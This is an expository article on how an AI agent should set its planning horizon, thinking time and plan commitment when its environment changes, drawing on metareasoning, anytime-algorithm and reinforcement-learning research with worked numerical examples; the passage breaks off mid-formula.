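# How deeply an AI agent should plan when its environment is volatile

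## What planning depth and volatility mean

An AI agent plans by predicting where different courses of action would lead and choosing one before it acts. More planning usually produces a better plan, but it takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. For example, the best route across a building when a robot starts planning may be blocked by the time the robot is partway along it. How much an agent should plan therefore depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Researchers have studied this dependence since the 1980s, at first with philosophical arguments and small simulated worlds, later with robots, and now with language models that operate computers. An early paper, *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990), describes an adjustable simulated world built to test whether the right way to ration an agent's reasoning depends on its environment.

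Planning depth covers how far ahead an agent looks, how long it computes, and how long it follows the resulting plan. Volatility is the rate at which the environment changes for reasons other than the agent's own actions.

### Agents, policies and plans

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The chapter notes that this definition is broad enough to include even a pocket calculator, though calling a calculator an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

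The simplest agents run on a reactive policy, a rule that maps the current observation straight to an action, with no search. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A reactive policy can also be a neural network. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) uses networks that turn an observation into an action in a single pass, which takes almost no time. Such policies are weak in unfamiliar situations, since a network that steers well through the layouts in its training data may steer badly through others.

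A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent chooses in advance by predicting their results. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes plans that an agent merely knows, like recipes, from plans that it has adopted. Adopted plans are the relevant kind here, and they save computation as well as producing actions. For example, an agent that has settled on being somewhere at one o'clock can ignore every option that would prevent it. The paper concludes that plans should be fairly stable, because otherwise they save no computation, and partial, because details about the far future are often not worth working out.

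A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a mouse and keyboard. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this alternation as a prompting method and left the model to determine when to reason and when to act. Such an agent may have no separate planning program. In that case, it plans in the text it generates, so the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) is a convenient measure of how much it computes.

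The usual mathematical model for all these kinds of agents is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, written γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, and it reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. A reward ten steps away keeps 35 percent of its value when γ is 0.9 and 90 percent when γ is 0.99. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

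This frame can represent a changing world up to a point. For example, a designer can include a building's doors in the state and their odds of opening or closing in the transition rule, if those odds are known and constant. The standard form omits thinking time, because the next state arrives only when the agent acts, however long it took to choose.

### The three settings

Planning depth covers three separate settings:

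- The **planning horizon** is how many future steps a plan considers.
- **Search effort** is how much computation goes into making one plan, in seconds, tokens or simulated steps.
- The **commitment length** is how many steps of the plan the agent carries out before it reconsiders.

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building, where people open and close doors all day, might plan 20 doors ahead, compute for two seconds, and pass four doors before planning again. Each door counts as one step. If the robot computes for ten seconds instead of two, only the search effort changes. It compares more routes through the same 20 doors and still plans again after four. If it computes for two seconds but plans only eight doors ahead, the horizon is shorter. The robot can examine the nearby routes more thoroughly, but it will miss a dead end at the twelfth door. If it keeps the original 20 doors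 and two seconds but plans again after every door, it can respond sooner to news of a closed door further on. It also computes more in total, because a 20-door trip takes 20 plans and 40 seconds of computing instead of five plans and ten seconds.

The settings are separate but constrain each other. A robot cannot carry out steps it has not planned, so the commitment length cannot exceed the horizon. Planning just as thoroughly over a longer horizon also takes more search. If every door offers two ways onward, eight doors give 256 routes and 20 doors give more than a million.

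Robot engineers already distinguish between these numbers. Many current robots run on a neural network that outputs a short sequence of actions, called a "chunk", all at once. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes such a robot using a prediction horizon *H* (the number of actions in a chunk), an execution horizon *s* (the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk) and an inference delay *d* (the number of control steps that pass while the network computes). Often *s* is about half of *H*. A large *s* makes the robot slow to respond to new information. A small *s* makes it jerky, because one chunk may lead the arm over an obstacle and the next chunk under it.

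The robot computes the next chunk while it is still moving, so the commitment length *s* must lie between the delay *d* and *H* − *d*, where *H* is the chunk length. If *s* is below *d*, the new chunk is not ready in time, and if it is above *H* − *d*, the old chunk runs out before the new one arrives. With a chunk of 50 actions and a delay of ten steps, *s* can be anything from 10 to 40. With a delay of 25 steps, *s* can only be 25, so heavy search effort can remove any choice of commitment length.

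Work on language-model agents tends to vary the planning horizon and the commitment length together. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines the planning horizon as the number of steps an agent plans before execution, and compares agents that plan one step with agents that write out the whole plan. An agent with a one-step plan has to reconsider after every step, so a short horizon also forces a short commitment. The full-plan agents in the study replanned when a tool call failed. With this replanning, they matched the accuracy of the step-by-step agents on questions about databases and documents, and used a half to a third of the tokens. The databases didn't change during the task, and Otani and colleagues allow that step-by-step planning may keep an advantage in environments that do change.

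Labiosa and Hanna tie the planning horizon, computation time and length of commitment together. A plan with a horizon of *k* steps takes 0.5*k* units of time to compute, and the agent then carries out all *k* steps without checking the environment again. A 15-step plan therefore takes 7.5 units of computing and 15 of acting. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, which is to teach an agent when to plan at all. But if the agent learns to avoid long plans, we can't tell from its choice whether the cause was the long horizon, the long computation or the long commitment.

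### Volatility, noise and model error

Suppose the delivery robot is not where its plan says it should be by now. Someone may have shut a door in its way, which is volatility. Its wheels may have slipped on a polished floor, as they do one time in ten. This is noise, random variation in what an action does while the rules stay the same. Or the map may show a corridor where there is a wall. This is model error, the difference between the agent's predictions and how the world behaves.

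*Intelligent Agents* draws similar distinctions using older terms. A dynamic environment can change while the agent deliberates. In a stochastic environment, the present state and the agent's action do not fully determine what happens next. An environment is "unknown" when the agent or its designer does not know its rules, so the term describes their knowledge rather than the environment itself.

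When doors close, it helps to look again and plan from current sensor readings. When wheels slip, the robot needs some spare time in its schedule and regular corrections to its position. It doesn't need to redraw the map or compute faster, since the floor is as slippery after ten seconds of computing as after one. When the map is wrong, planning more often does little by itself, because the robot will keep planning the same route into the same wall. Somebody has to correct the map, or the robot has to learn from the collision. A shorter horizon can limit the damage in the meantime. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes how an unchecked model's predictions drift away from reality over a long simulated sequence. Fitting the model to the environment's real rules recovers much of what was lost to the drift.

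When an agent learns from experience, volatility and noise call for opposite responses. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, show this with a standard statistical tool, the Kalman filter. Say the robot keeps an estimate of how long the elevator takes. After each ride it moves the estimate by some fraction of the surprise, and the best fraction, the learning rate, is

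(*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

where *w* is the robot's present uncertainty, *v* the volatility of the true waiting time and *s* the noise in single waits. With *w* = 1, *v* = 1 and *s* = 2, the learning rate is 0.5. Raise the volatility to 5 and it climbs to 0.75, because old experience has gone stale. Raise the noise to 6 instead and it falls to 0.25, because one slow ride means little. (The noise here is in what the robot measures and not in what its actions do, but a single surprise is poor evidence of change in either case.)

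It takes a series of rides, not one slow ride, to tell whether volatility or noise is the cause. Volatility makes successive outcomes more alike, and noise makes them less alike. An elevator with a failing motor is slow every time, while an erratic one is slow on one ride and quick on the next. A learner that allows for only one of these explanations responds to the other in the wrong direction. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* reports simulations in which a learner that did not model noise sped up its learning as noise rose, and one that did not model volatility slowed down as volatility rose. The likely counterparts in planning are a robot that discards its route whenever a wheel slips and one that treats a closed door as a chance failure and tries the same route again.

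The contrast is less sharp for commitment length, because noise also disrupts a plan that an agent carries out without checking its position. Labiosa and Hanna trained a controller to choose between a reactive policy and plans of three lengths, then added noise to the actions. At the lowest noise level (in the grid worlds, a one-in-ten chance of a random action), the share of reactive choices rose from about 45 to 70 percent, and long plans fell from about 20 to 5 percent. Nothing in these environments moved while the planner computed, so volatility played no part. Errors accumulated because the agent could not check its position until the plan ended. This is good evidence against long commitments under noise but much weaker evidence against long horizons, since an agent that could correct itself along the way might have kept planning far ahead.

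### Two ways in which change does damage

An environment can change while an agent is planning and while it is carrying out the plan. Bratman and colleagues described both problems in 1988. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that a change will invalidate its starting assumptions. Planning programs of the time were designed as if the starting conditions would stay fixed until execution began, and many as if only the agent's own actions would change the world during execution.

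Most work on language-model agents still assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent reasons, according to Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished reasoning. In their version of Snake, the snake keeps moving in its current direction until a new instruction arrives. One model reasoned at length about a position that the snake had already left, and its plan drove the snake into a wall.

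Even a quickly computed plan can fail during execution if the agent commits to it for a long time while the environment changes. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it.

Both delays increase the age of the observation behind an action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a robot that needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions and then acts every 20 milliseconds. Its first action rests on an observation 100 milliseconds old, and its 25th on one 580 milliseconds old, even though the robot is issuing 50 commands a second. Similarly, in the building with the doors, if a door has a 5 percent chance of opening or closing during each step, the probability that it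 has not changed since the robot last observed it is 81 percent after four steps and 36 percent after 20, whether the robot spent those steps driving or computing.

Less search effort shortens the wait before the first action, and a shorter commitment lets the later actions rest on more recent observations. But a shorter commitment also requires planning more often, which takes more computing. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, treats the right balance as an open question and doubts that any fixed commitment length will suit every situation. A robot arm crossing empty space can commit for longer than one that is touching something or about to do something irreversible. *React When You Need To* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that waits longer between computations while little around it has changed.

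What counts as fast change depends on the agent's own speed. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI models play 100 small games through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, passed 9 percent of the games at natural speed, 57 percent when they ran 64 times slower, and 75 percent when each game paused until the model acted. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58 to 66 percent on versions that did not require real-time play, and from 8 to 9 percent on the live versions. The difference on the live versions was one game, which could easily be chance.

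An agent in a changing world therefore has to make four decisions, which build on one another. The first is when to stop computing and act. This depends on the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from computing further minus the loss that the extra computing causes. The second is how far ahead to plan. The standard technique here is model-predictive control, in which the agent plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first step or steps, then plans again from the newly observed state. The third is how long to commit to a plan. Some plans will fail however these three are decided, so the agent must also detect when a plan has failed and decide whether to repair, replace or abandon it.

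## When to stop thinking and act

Once the delivery robot has found a usable route, it can set off or keep searching for a better one. Choosing between the two is a problem of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop.

### The value of computation

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory, however much reasoning that takes, while type II also accounts for the time and effort spent reasoning. The robot should search until it has the best route under the type I standard, but under type II it may do better to leave earlier with a slightly worse one. Good later applied the idea to game-playing programs, which must decide how much to search before each move.

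In 1987, Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, developed type II rationality into a method for medical software. The method keeps the value of an answer separate from the cost of computing it, which includes any harm from the delay. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation (EVC) from these two parts. In slightly simplified notation, it is

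EVC = [Σ *p*(*v′*) *U*(*v′*) − *U*(*v*)] − [*C*(*r′*) − *C*(*r*)]

*v* is the current answer and *U*(*v*) is its value. Further computing might produce any of several answers *v′*, each with probability *p*(*v′*), and Σ sums over them. *C*(*r*) is the penalty for the time and memory used so far, and *C*(*r′*) is the penalty after the further computing. Suppose the robot has a 60-second route, and another second of search has a 30 percent chance of finding a 50-second one. The search would shorten the route by three seconds on average and take one second, for a net saving of two seconds, so the robot should continue.

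Horvitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator, and it should recommend one if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. If the estimate is so far above the threshold that more computing could not bring it below, refining it has no value. And if her breathing is failing, the ventilator helps less the longer it is delayed.

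Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this accounting to the individual steps of a search. Their central quantity is the value of computation (VOC), which can be written as

VOC = E[*U′*(*α′*) − *U′*(*α*)] − *C*

where *α* is the action that looks best now, *α′* is the action that will look best after the computation, *U′* is the agent's estimate of an action's value after the computation, E denotes the expected value, and *C* is the cost of computing. If the computation leaves the choice of action unchanged, *α′* equals *α* and the gain is zero.

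For example, the robot estimates 60 seconds for a route along the corridor and 65 seconds for one across the courtyard. It could spend one second simulating the courtyard route more carefully. If the new estimate is equally likely to be 50 or 80 seconds, the robot has an even chance of switching routes and saving ten seconds. The expected gain is five seconds, and subtracting the second spent simulating leaves a value of computation of four seconds. If the new estimate can only be 62 or 68 seconds, the robot will take the corridor either way, and the simulation wastes a second.

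Russell and Wefald built a program for the board game Othello that chose its search steps by their estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula for judging positions, so the advantage came from better choices about what to compute.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

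An agent can choose when to stop planning only if stopping early leaves it with a usable answer, and many algorithms give none until they finish. In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* constructs such procedures for two standard problems, including finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

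Horvitz had described similar properties a year earlier. The answer's value should never fall as computing continues, should change smoothly with the time available, and should eventually reach the best possible value. Horvitz noted that such methods usually take longer to reach the complete solution than methods that produce nothing until the end, because producing usable intermediate answers requires extra work.

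A performance profile describes how the quality of an anytime algorithm's answer grows with computing time. An engineer can construct one by running the planner on many sample problems and recording the average quality after one second, two seconds and so on. Given a profile and a cost of delay, the best stopping time is a matter of calculus. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, use a profile in which quality after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. If each second of delay costs *c*, the agent should stop when the next moment of computing adds exactly as much quality as it costs, which happens at

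*t* = (1/*k*) · ln(*k*/*c*)

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best computing time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. Doubling the delay penalty *c* to 0.08 cuts the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If *c* is at least as large as *k*, the agent should not compute at all.

An average performance profile can give the wrong planning time for a particular problem. Suppose five seconds of route planning is best on average. The planner may find an excellent route in one second on an easy morning, but on a hard one it may still have only a poor route after five seconds, with a better one almost ready. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, therefore combines performance profiles with monitoring, or checking the planner's progress while it runs.

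A monitor needs a more detailed profile, which gives the probability of each later quality for each current quality. A designer can then work backward from the latest possible stopping time to calculate whether to stop or continue at every combination of time and quality. Monitoring also takes time, and its estimate of the current plan's quality may be wrong. Hansen and Zilberstein's (1996) technique accounts for both problems, as well as for variation in the algorithm's performance and changes in a solution's value over time.

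### How volatility changes the best thinking time

Horvitz represented urgency as a discount factor that multiplies the value of the answer and shrinks as time passes. The discounted value rises at first because the answer is improving, then falls once the loss from delay outweighs further improvement, so the agent should stop thinking and act at the peak.

A steeper discount moves the peak earlier and may also change which method is best. Horvitz compared two methods of estimating a patient's condition, one that improved faster at the start and one that was slower but eventually more precise. The slower method was better under moderate time pressure, and the faster one was better when the patient was deteriorating. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapsed, a stored default rule could be better than both. Such a rule is effectively a reactive policy, so when a situation is urgent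 enough, it can be best not to plan at all.

A small model, devised here as an illustration and not taken from any of these works, shows how the best thinking time depends on volatility. Suppose that the quality of a plan after *t* seconds of computing is 1 − e^(−*at*), where *a* is the speed of improvement. Suppose also that changes in the world arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and that any change makes the plan worthless. The probability that the plan survives *t* seconds of thought is then e^(−*λt*), and its expected value is

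*V*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*at*)) · e^(−*λt*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*e^(−*at*) = *λ*(1 − e^(−*at*)). The left side is the rate at which quality is growing, and the right side is the rate at which the agent is losing it to possible changes. Solving for *t* gives the best thinking time:

*t* = (1/*a*) · ln(1 + *a*/*λ*)

With *a* = 1 per second, the results are:

| Changes per second (*λ*) | Best thinking time | Quality reached | Probability that the plan survives | Expected value |
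|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 s | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 s | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.7 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Raising *λ* from 0.01 to 1 makes the world a hundred times more volatile but shortens the best thinking time by a factor of less than seven, from about 4.6 seconds to 0.7. An agent that ignores the change can still lose nearly all of its plan's expected value. If it thinks for 4.6 seconds when *λ* is 1, that value is 0.01 instead of 0.25. Thinking too little also lowers the value when *λ* is 0.01, where stopping after 0.7 seconds gives about 0.5 instead of 0.95.

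An agent with a faster computer does best by thinking for less time, but it gets more done in that time. With *a* = 10 and *λ* = 1, the best thinking time falls from 0.7 to 0.24 seconds, and the expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.72. The expected value depends only on the ratio of *a* to *λ*, so an agent that computes ten times faster does equally well in a world that changes ten times faster.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a change destroys all of the plan's value. If it destroys only half, the best thinking time at *λ* = 0.1 rises from 2.4 to 3.2 seconds. At *λ* = 1 there is no best time, because the expected value becomes (1 − e^(−2*t*))/2, which keeps growing as the agent thinks. The agent keeps at least half of the plan's value however long it takes, and the model includes no other penalty for delay. Engineers therefore need to know how much damage a typical change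 does as well as how often changes happen.

The model also assumes that the agent cannot see the change. An agent that could see it would start planning again and lose only the time already spent, so it would have less reason to hurry. The formula best describes a robot that plans from a single snapshot and then acts without looking again. It also applies one rate of change to every plan, but some plans have their own deadlines, such as a route through a door that locks at six.

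### Looking one step ahead

An agent rarely has a formula for how much further thinking will help. A common shortcut is the myopic rule, in which the agent assumes it can do at most one more computation and does it only if the expected gain exceeds the loss from acting later. The agent applies the rule again after each computation, so it may think for a long time even though it never looks more than one computation ahead.

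The rule is optimal if returns diminish and the penalty for each further step of computing does not fall. Then, if the next step isn't worth its penalty, no later step will be either. Horvitz and Breese's example with the smooth profile meets both conditions. Each second adds less quality than the one before and carries the same penalty, so the agent should stop as soon as the next second isn't worth it.

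The myopic rule fails when plan quality improves in jumps. Suppose the robot has a 60-second route and its planner has started to explore the courtyard. Two more seconds of search will improve nothing, but a third will reveal a 40-second route. Under the myopic rule, the robot leaves now, because searching for one more second would bring the total to 61 seconds. Three seconds of search would have brought it down to 43. The rule also fails when two computations can change the decision together but neither can do so alone. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that their version of the assumption was "untenable in general", despite their success with it at Othello.

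In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) say that jumps in solution quality are common in real planners. A robot's planner may refine a path on one side of an obstacle for some time, then find a much shorter path on the other side. In their experiments, the planner almost always needed more than one computing interval to produce any solution. An agent following the myopic rule would have seen no improvement after the first interval, expected none from the next, and acted immediately.

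When every computation has the same cost, the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that, in such problems, the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic rule recommends computing. This is because the agent could always compute once and then stop, and if doing that is better than stopping now, stopping now cannot be optimal.

The same work also shows that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For example, if knowing everything about the building would save the robot ten seconds on average, and each computation takes half a second, the robot should do no more than 20 computations on average.

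### Thinking while the world moves

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), studied agents whose situation can change while they think. One of their examples is a Mars rover that must decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. They treat thinking as an action, which they call NOP (for "no operation"). Like any other action, it uses resources and may change the agent's state. A drone that pauses to think must use energy to hover or else drift with the wind.

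At each step, the agent either follows its current plan or thinks for another interval. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and the state of the planner, so Lin and colleagues combine the two into a larger Markov decision process. They prove that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one. But it still takes more work than finding the best plan, so it doesn't save any planning time. Even writing down the larger problem may require running the planner to the end to see what it would do.

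Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, and these limits fall as planning continues. The method assumes that the next fall will be no larger than the last, and uses this to estimate the chance that a different action will become the best choice and how much that would save. It looks only one thinking step ahead. They tried looking further, but the errors in successive predictions accumulated and performance was poor.

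On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds, the method did better than every fixed rule tested, including rules tuned to the particular penalties, when the agent stayed in place while thinking. In another test, the penalty for thinking or acting was about ten times as high in the starting cell as elsewhere. The method correctly moved the agent away before doing most of its thinking, while a rule that did all its thinking at the start performed very badly.

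The results were worse when the wind could carry the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. Thinking for one to three steps at the start and then only acting was close to optimal. The metareasoning method did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind pushed the agent into a cell it had never visited. It had no record of the planner's progress there, so it stopped to think, and the wind pushed it into another unfamiliar cell. The method performed much better when the researchers added winds that made it easier to recover. A rule for when to think therefore needs a safe response to unfamiliar situations, and thinking longer may not be safe in a fast-moving environment.

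### Learning when to stop

Another approach is to learn a stopping policy from experience with a particular planner. Budd and colleagues did this in 2024 with reinforcement learning, which improves a system's behavior through trial and error. Their controller decides, up to 20 times per problem, whether to keep planning or carry out the current plan. It receives a summary of the planner's progress, a few facts about the problem and the penalty for thinking. It can also switch the planner between quick, rough search and slower, more exact search.

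Many planners for uncertain environments can only roughly estimate how good their current plan is, so the controller has to infer this from experience. In effect, it learns a performance profile that depends on the kind of problem.

Budd and colleagues tested the controller on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated worlds, one where a submarine collects treasure and one where a car drives around a racetrack. The learned controller had a lower total cost than controllers that relied on explicit estimates of plan quality. An estimate that took little computation was inaccurate early on and made the controller stop too soon. An accurate estimate increased the computation needed for thinking by 50 to 100 percent, and the controller using it learned to stop almost immediately.

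The learned controller stopped sooner and used rougher search when the penalty for thinking was high. In the treasure world, removing the information about the problem, including this penalty, did more harm than removing any other part of the system, because the controller could then only adapt to the average problem. In a volatile environment, a controller without information about the current rate of change will presumably act as if the rate were the average from its training.

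The 2024 controller did all its planning before the first action. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) extends it to agents that alternate between planning and acting. Such an agent can postpone planning until it knows more or reaches a better place to plan. The paper tests the extended controller on a racetrack where an obstacle might block the nearer of two finish lines, and in a world where a robot absorbs radiation, even while planning, at a rate that depends on its location.

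A method's excess cost is the amount by which its cost exceeds that of an optimal policy that needs no planning time. On the racetrack, Lin and colleagues' method had 1.37 times the new controller's excess cost, the 2024 controller had 1.30 times, and the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 1.51 times. The differences were much larger in the radiation world, where Lin and colleagues' method had 2.4 times the new controller's excess cost and the 2024 controller had 2.9 times.

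The radiation result is good evidence against looking only one step ahead. Lin and colleagues' method accounts for the danger of planning at the robot's present location, but not for the possibility of moving to a safer place nearby. In one run, the new controller planned briefly at the start, moved to an area of low radiation, and did its longest planning there. It then paused to plan only once more on an 80-step journey. The controller performed about as well when it could not adjust the planner's search style, so most of its advantage came from choosing when and where to plan.

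The evidence about volatility is less direct. The car could keep rolling while its planner ran, but the obstacle and the radiation did not change. The planner also had an accurate model of the environment, and the controller trained on 10,000 problems like those in the test. A delivery robot would be guaranteed neither an accurate model nor familiar problems if its building became much busier than in training. Language models trained to decide how long to reason raise similar questions about unfamiliar conditions.

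### The cost of deciding how long to think

Metareasoning takes time too. If an agent must calculate whether to keep planning, it seems that it should first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues describe this infinite regress as one reason optimal metareasoning is impractical. Even the first level can take too much time. The failed controller in Budd and colleagues' 2024 experiments evaluated the plan at every step, which used up the time that better decisions might have saved.

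Horvitz and Breese answer the objection by treating metareasoning as another use of a limited budget. They divide the total time into three parts:

*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent solving the problem, *t*ₘ is the time spent working out how to solve it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time needed to choose how best to divide time between the two. If the benefits of metareasoning follow a known formula, choosing the division only requires putting a few numbers into an equation. That takes a small, constant time (0.01 seconds in one example), and the regress ends there.

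Suppose the robot needs a route with 90 percent of the best possible quality, and its planner follows the profile 1 − e^(−*kt*) with *k* = 0.1. Planning directly takes 23 seconds. If each second spent choosing a search method raises *k* by 0.1, the robot should spend 3.8 seconds choosing and 4.8 seconds planning, for a total of 8.6 seconds. If each second of choosing raises *k* by only 0.004, the robot should start planning at once.

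This reply works if someone has measured beforehand how quickly the planner improves and how much delay worsens the outcome. The difficult reasoning then happens during design, when there is plenty of time. Learned controllers use the same approach. They need hundreds of thousands of training steps, but once trained, they make each decision with very little computing. So the regress doesn't in principle prevent useful metareasoning, which only has to save more time than it takes. But a rule fixed during design can become wrong when the environment changes, and the agent may not have the time or information to work out a new one.

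People also seem to think longer when thinking is more useful. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million online games. They measured the benefit of thinking about each position as the difference in estimated chance of winning between the moves a chess program chose after a very shallow search and after a deep one. In games where each player had ten minutes, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when the deeper search raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. The relationship was stronger among better players, which suggests that knowing when to think is part of their skill. Players may rely on quick cues that a position is worth more thought; Russek and colleagues do not assume that they consciously calculate the value of computation.

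## How far ahead to look

Once the delivery robot has a rule for when to stop computing, it still has to decide how far ahead to plan. A longer horizon can reveal dead ends that a shorter one would miss, so a robot with unlimited computing and accurate predictions should look as far ahead as it can. If its predictions are inaccurate, a longer horizon can produce a worse plan, even with unlimited computing.

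### Why a longer horizon can give a worse plan

The more routes a planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks best only because the map is wrong about it. Suppose all routes actually take equally long, and the robot's time estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five seconds. If the robot compares the 256 routes through eight doors, the one that looks fastest will on average take about 14 seconds longer than estimated. With the million or so routes through 20 doors, the average difference rises to about 24 seconds. Real routes share corridors, so their errors are not independent, but the same tendency, which statisticians call overfitting, remains.

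Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a version of this for Markov decision processes. They distinguish the discount factor that defines the task, γₑ, from a possibly smaller discount factor, γ, that the agent uses when it plans. By a common conversion, a discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 gives ten steps and 0.99 gives 100. The agent doesn't know the environment's transition rule, so it estimates the rule by observing the result of each action in each state *n* times, then computes the best policy for the estimated model. The planning loss is how far this policy falls short of the best possible policy in the real environment, measured with γₑ from the state where the shortfall is largest.

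With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the planning loss is no more than

*R*(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2*R* / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2*SAN*/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

*R* is the largest possible reward per step, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *N* is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one transition rule, with the rewards and γ held fixed.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from looking less far than the task requires. It equals *R* times the difference between the two horizons, so it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The part after the plus sign is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon but shrinks only with the square root of *n*, so an agent that doubles its horizon needs at least 16 times as much data to keep this part from growing. *N* also increases with γ. When γ is 0, the agent takes whichever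 action gives the largest immediate reward, so errors in its transition model cannot affect its choice. When γ is close to 1 in an environment with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look optimal under some model. Since one part falls and the other rises as the horizon lengthens, an intermediate horizon generally gives the lowest bound.

The bound shows why the tradeoff exists but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, 50 samples of each action in each state, 95 percent confidence, *R* = 1 and γₑ = 0.99, the bound is at least about 99.5 at every horizon, while the largest possible loss is 100.

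The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size, with γₑ set to 0.99. The agent estimated its model using 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. As γ rose from 0, the loss typically fell and then rose. The best γ averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps, although the task had a horizon of 100. The best γ increased as the agent collected more data.

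A similar pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the search was incomplete. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures from its current situation. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Volatility can therefore shorten the best horizon indirectly, because an agent that has to act sooner can run fewer simulations and should usually look less far ahead.

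None of these environments changed over time, so the experiments are evidence about model error, not volatility. But volatility can cause the same shortage of data. If a building's layout changes every week, the robot can learn much about the current layout only from this week's trips, so *n* stays small however many years the robot has worked there.

An agent can also use its data to choose a horizon. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, computed policies from two of them using various values of γ, and evaluated each policy on a model estimated from the remaining part. They repeated this for each part and chose the γ with the best average result, which gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ at every data size. But in a volatile environment, the part held back for evaluation may be as out of date as the rest.

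### How the best horizon depends on the problem

Even with a perfect model, there is a point beyond which looking further changes nothing. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe this point using the Blackwell discount factor, written β here. For any discount factor of β or more, the optimal policy stays the same. They divide the planning loss into a bias, which is the loss from planning with a γ below β even if the model is perfect, and a variance, which is the further loss from using an estimated model. (This division differs slightly from that of Jiang and colleagues.)

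Two properties of the problem limit the bias. The action variation *a* measures how much the choice of action can affect the next state. It is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions, and ranges from 0 to 2. The value variation *κ* is the difference in value between the best and worst states to be in. An earlier result by Jiang, Singh and Tewari says that the bias is no more than

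*κ* · (*a*/2)(β − γ) / [(1 − β)(1 − β(1 − *a*/2))]

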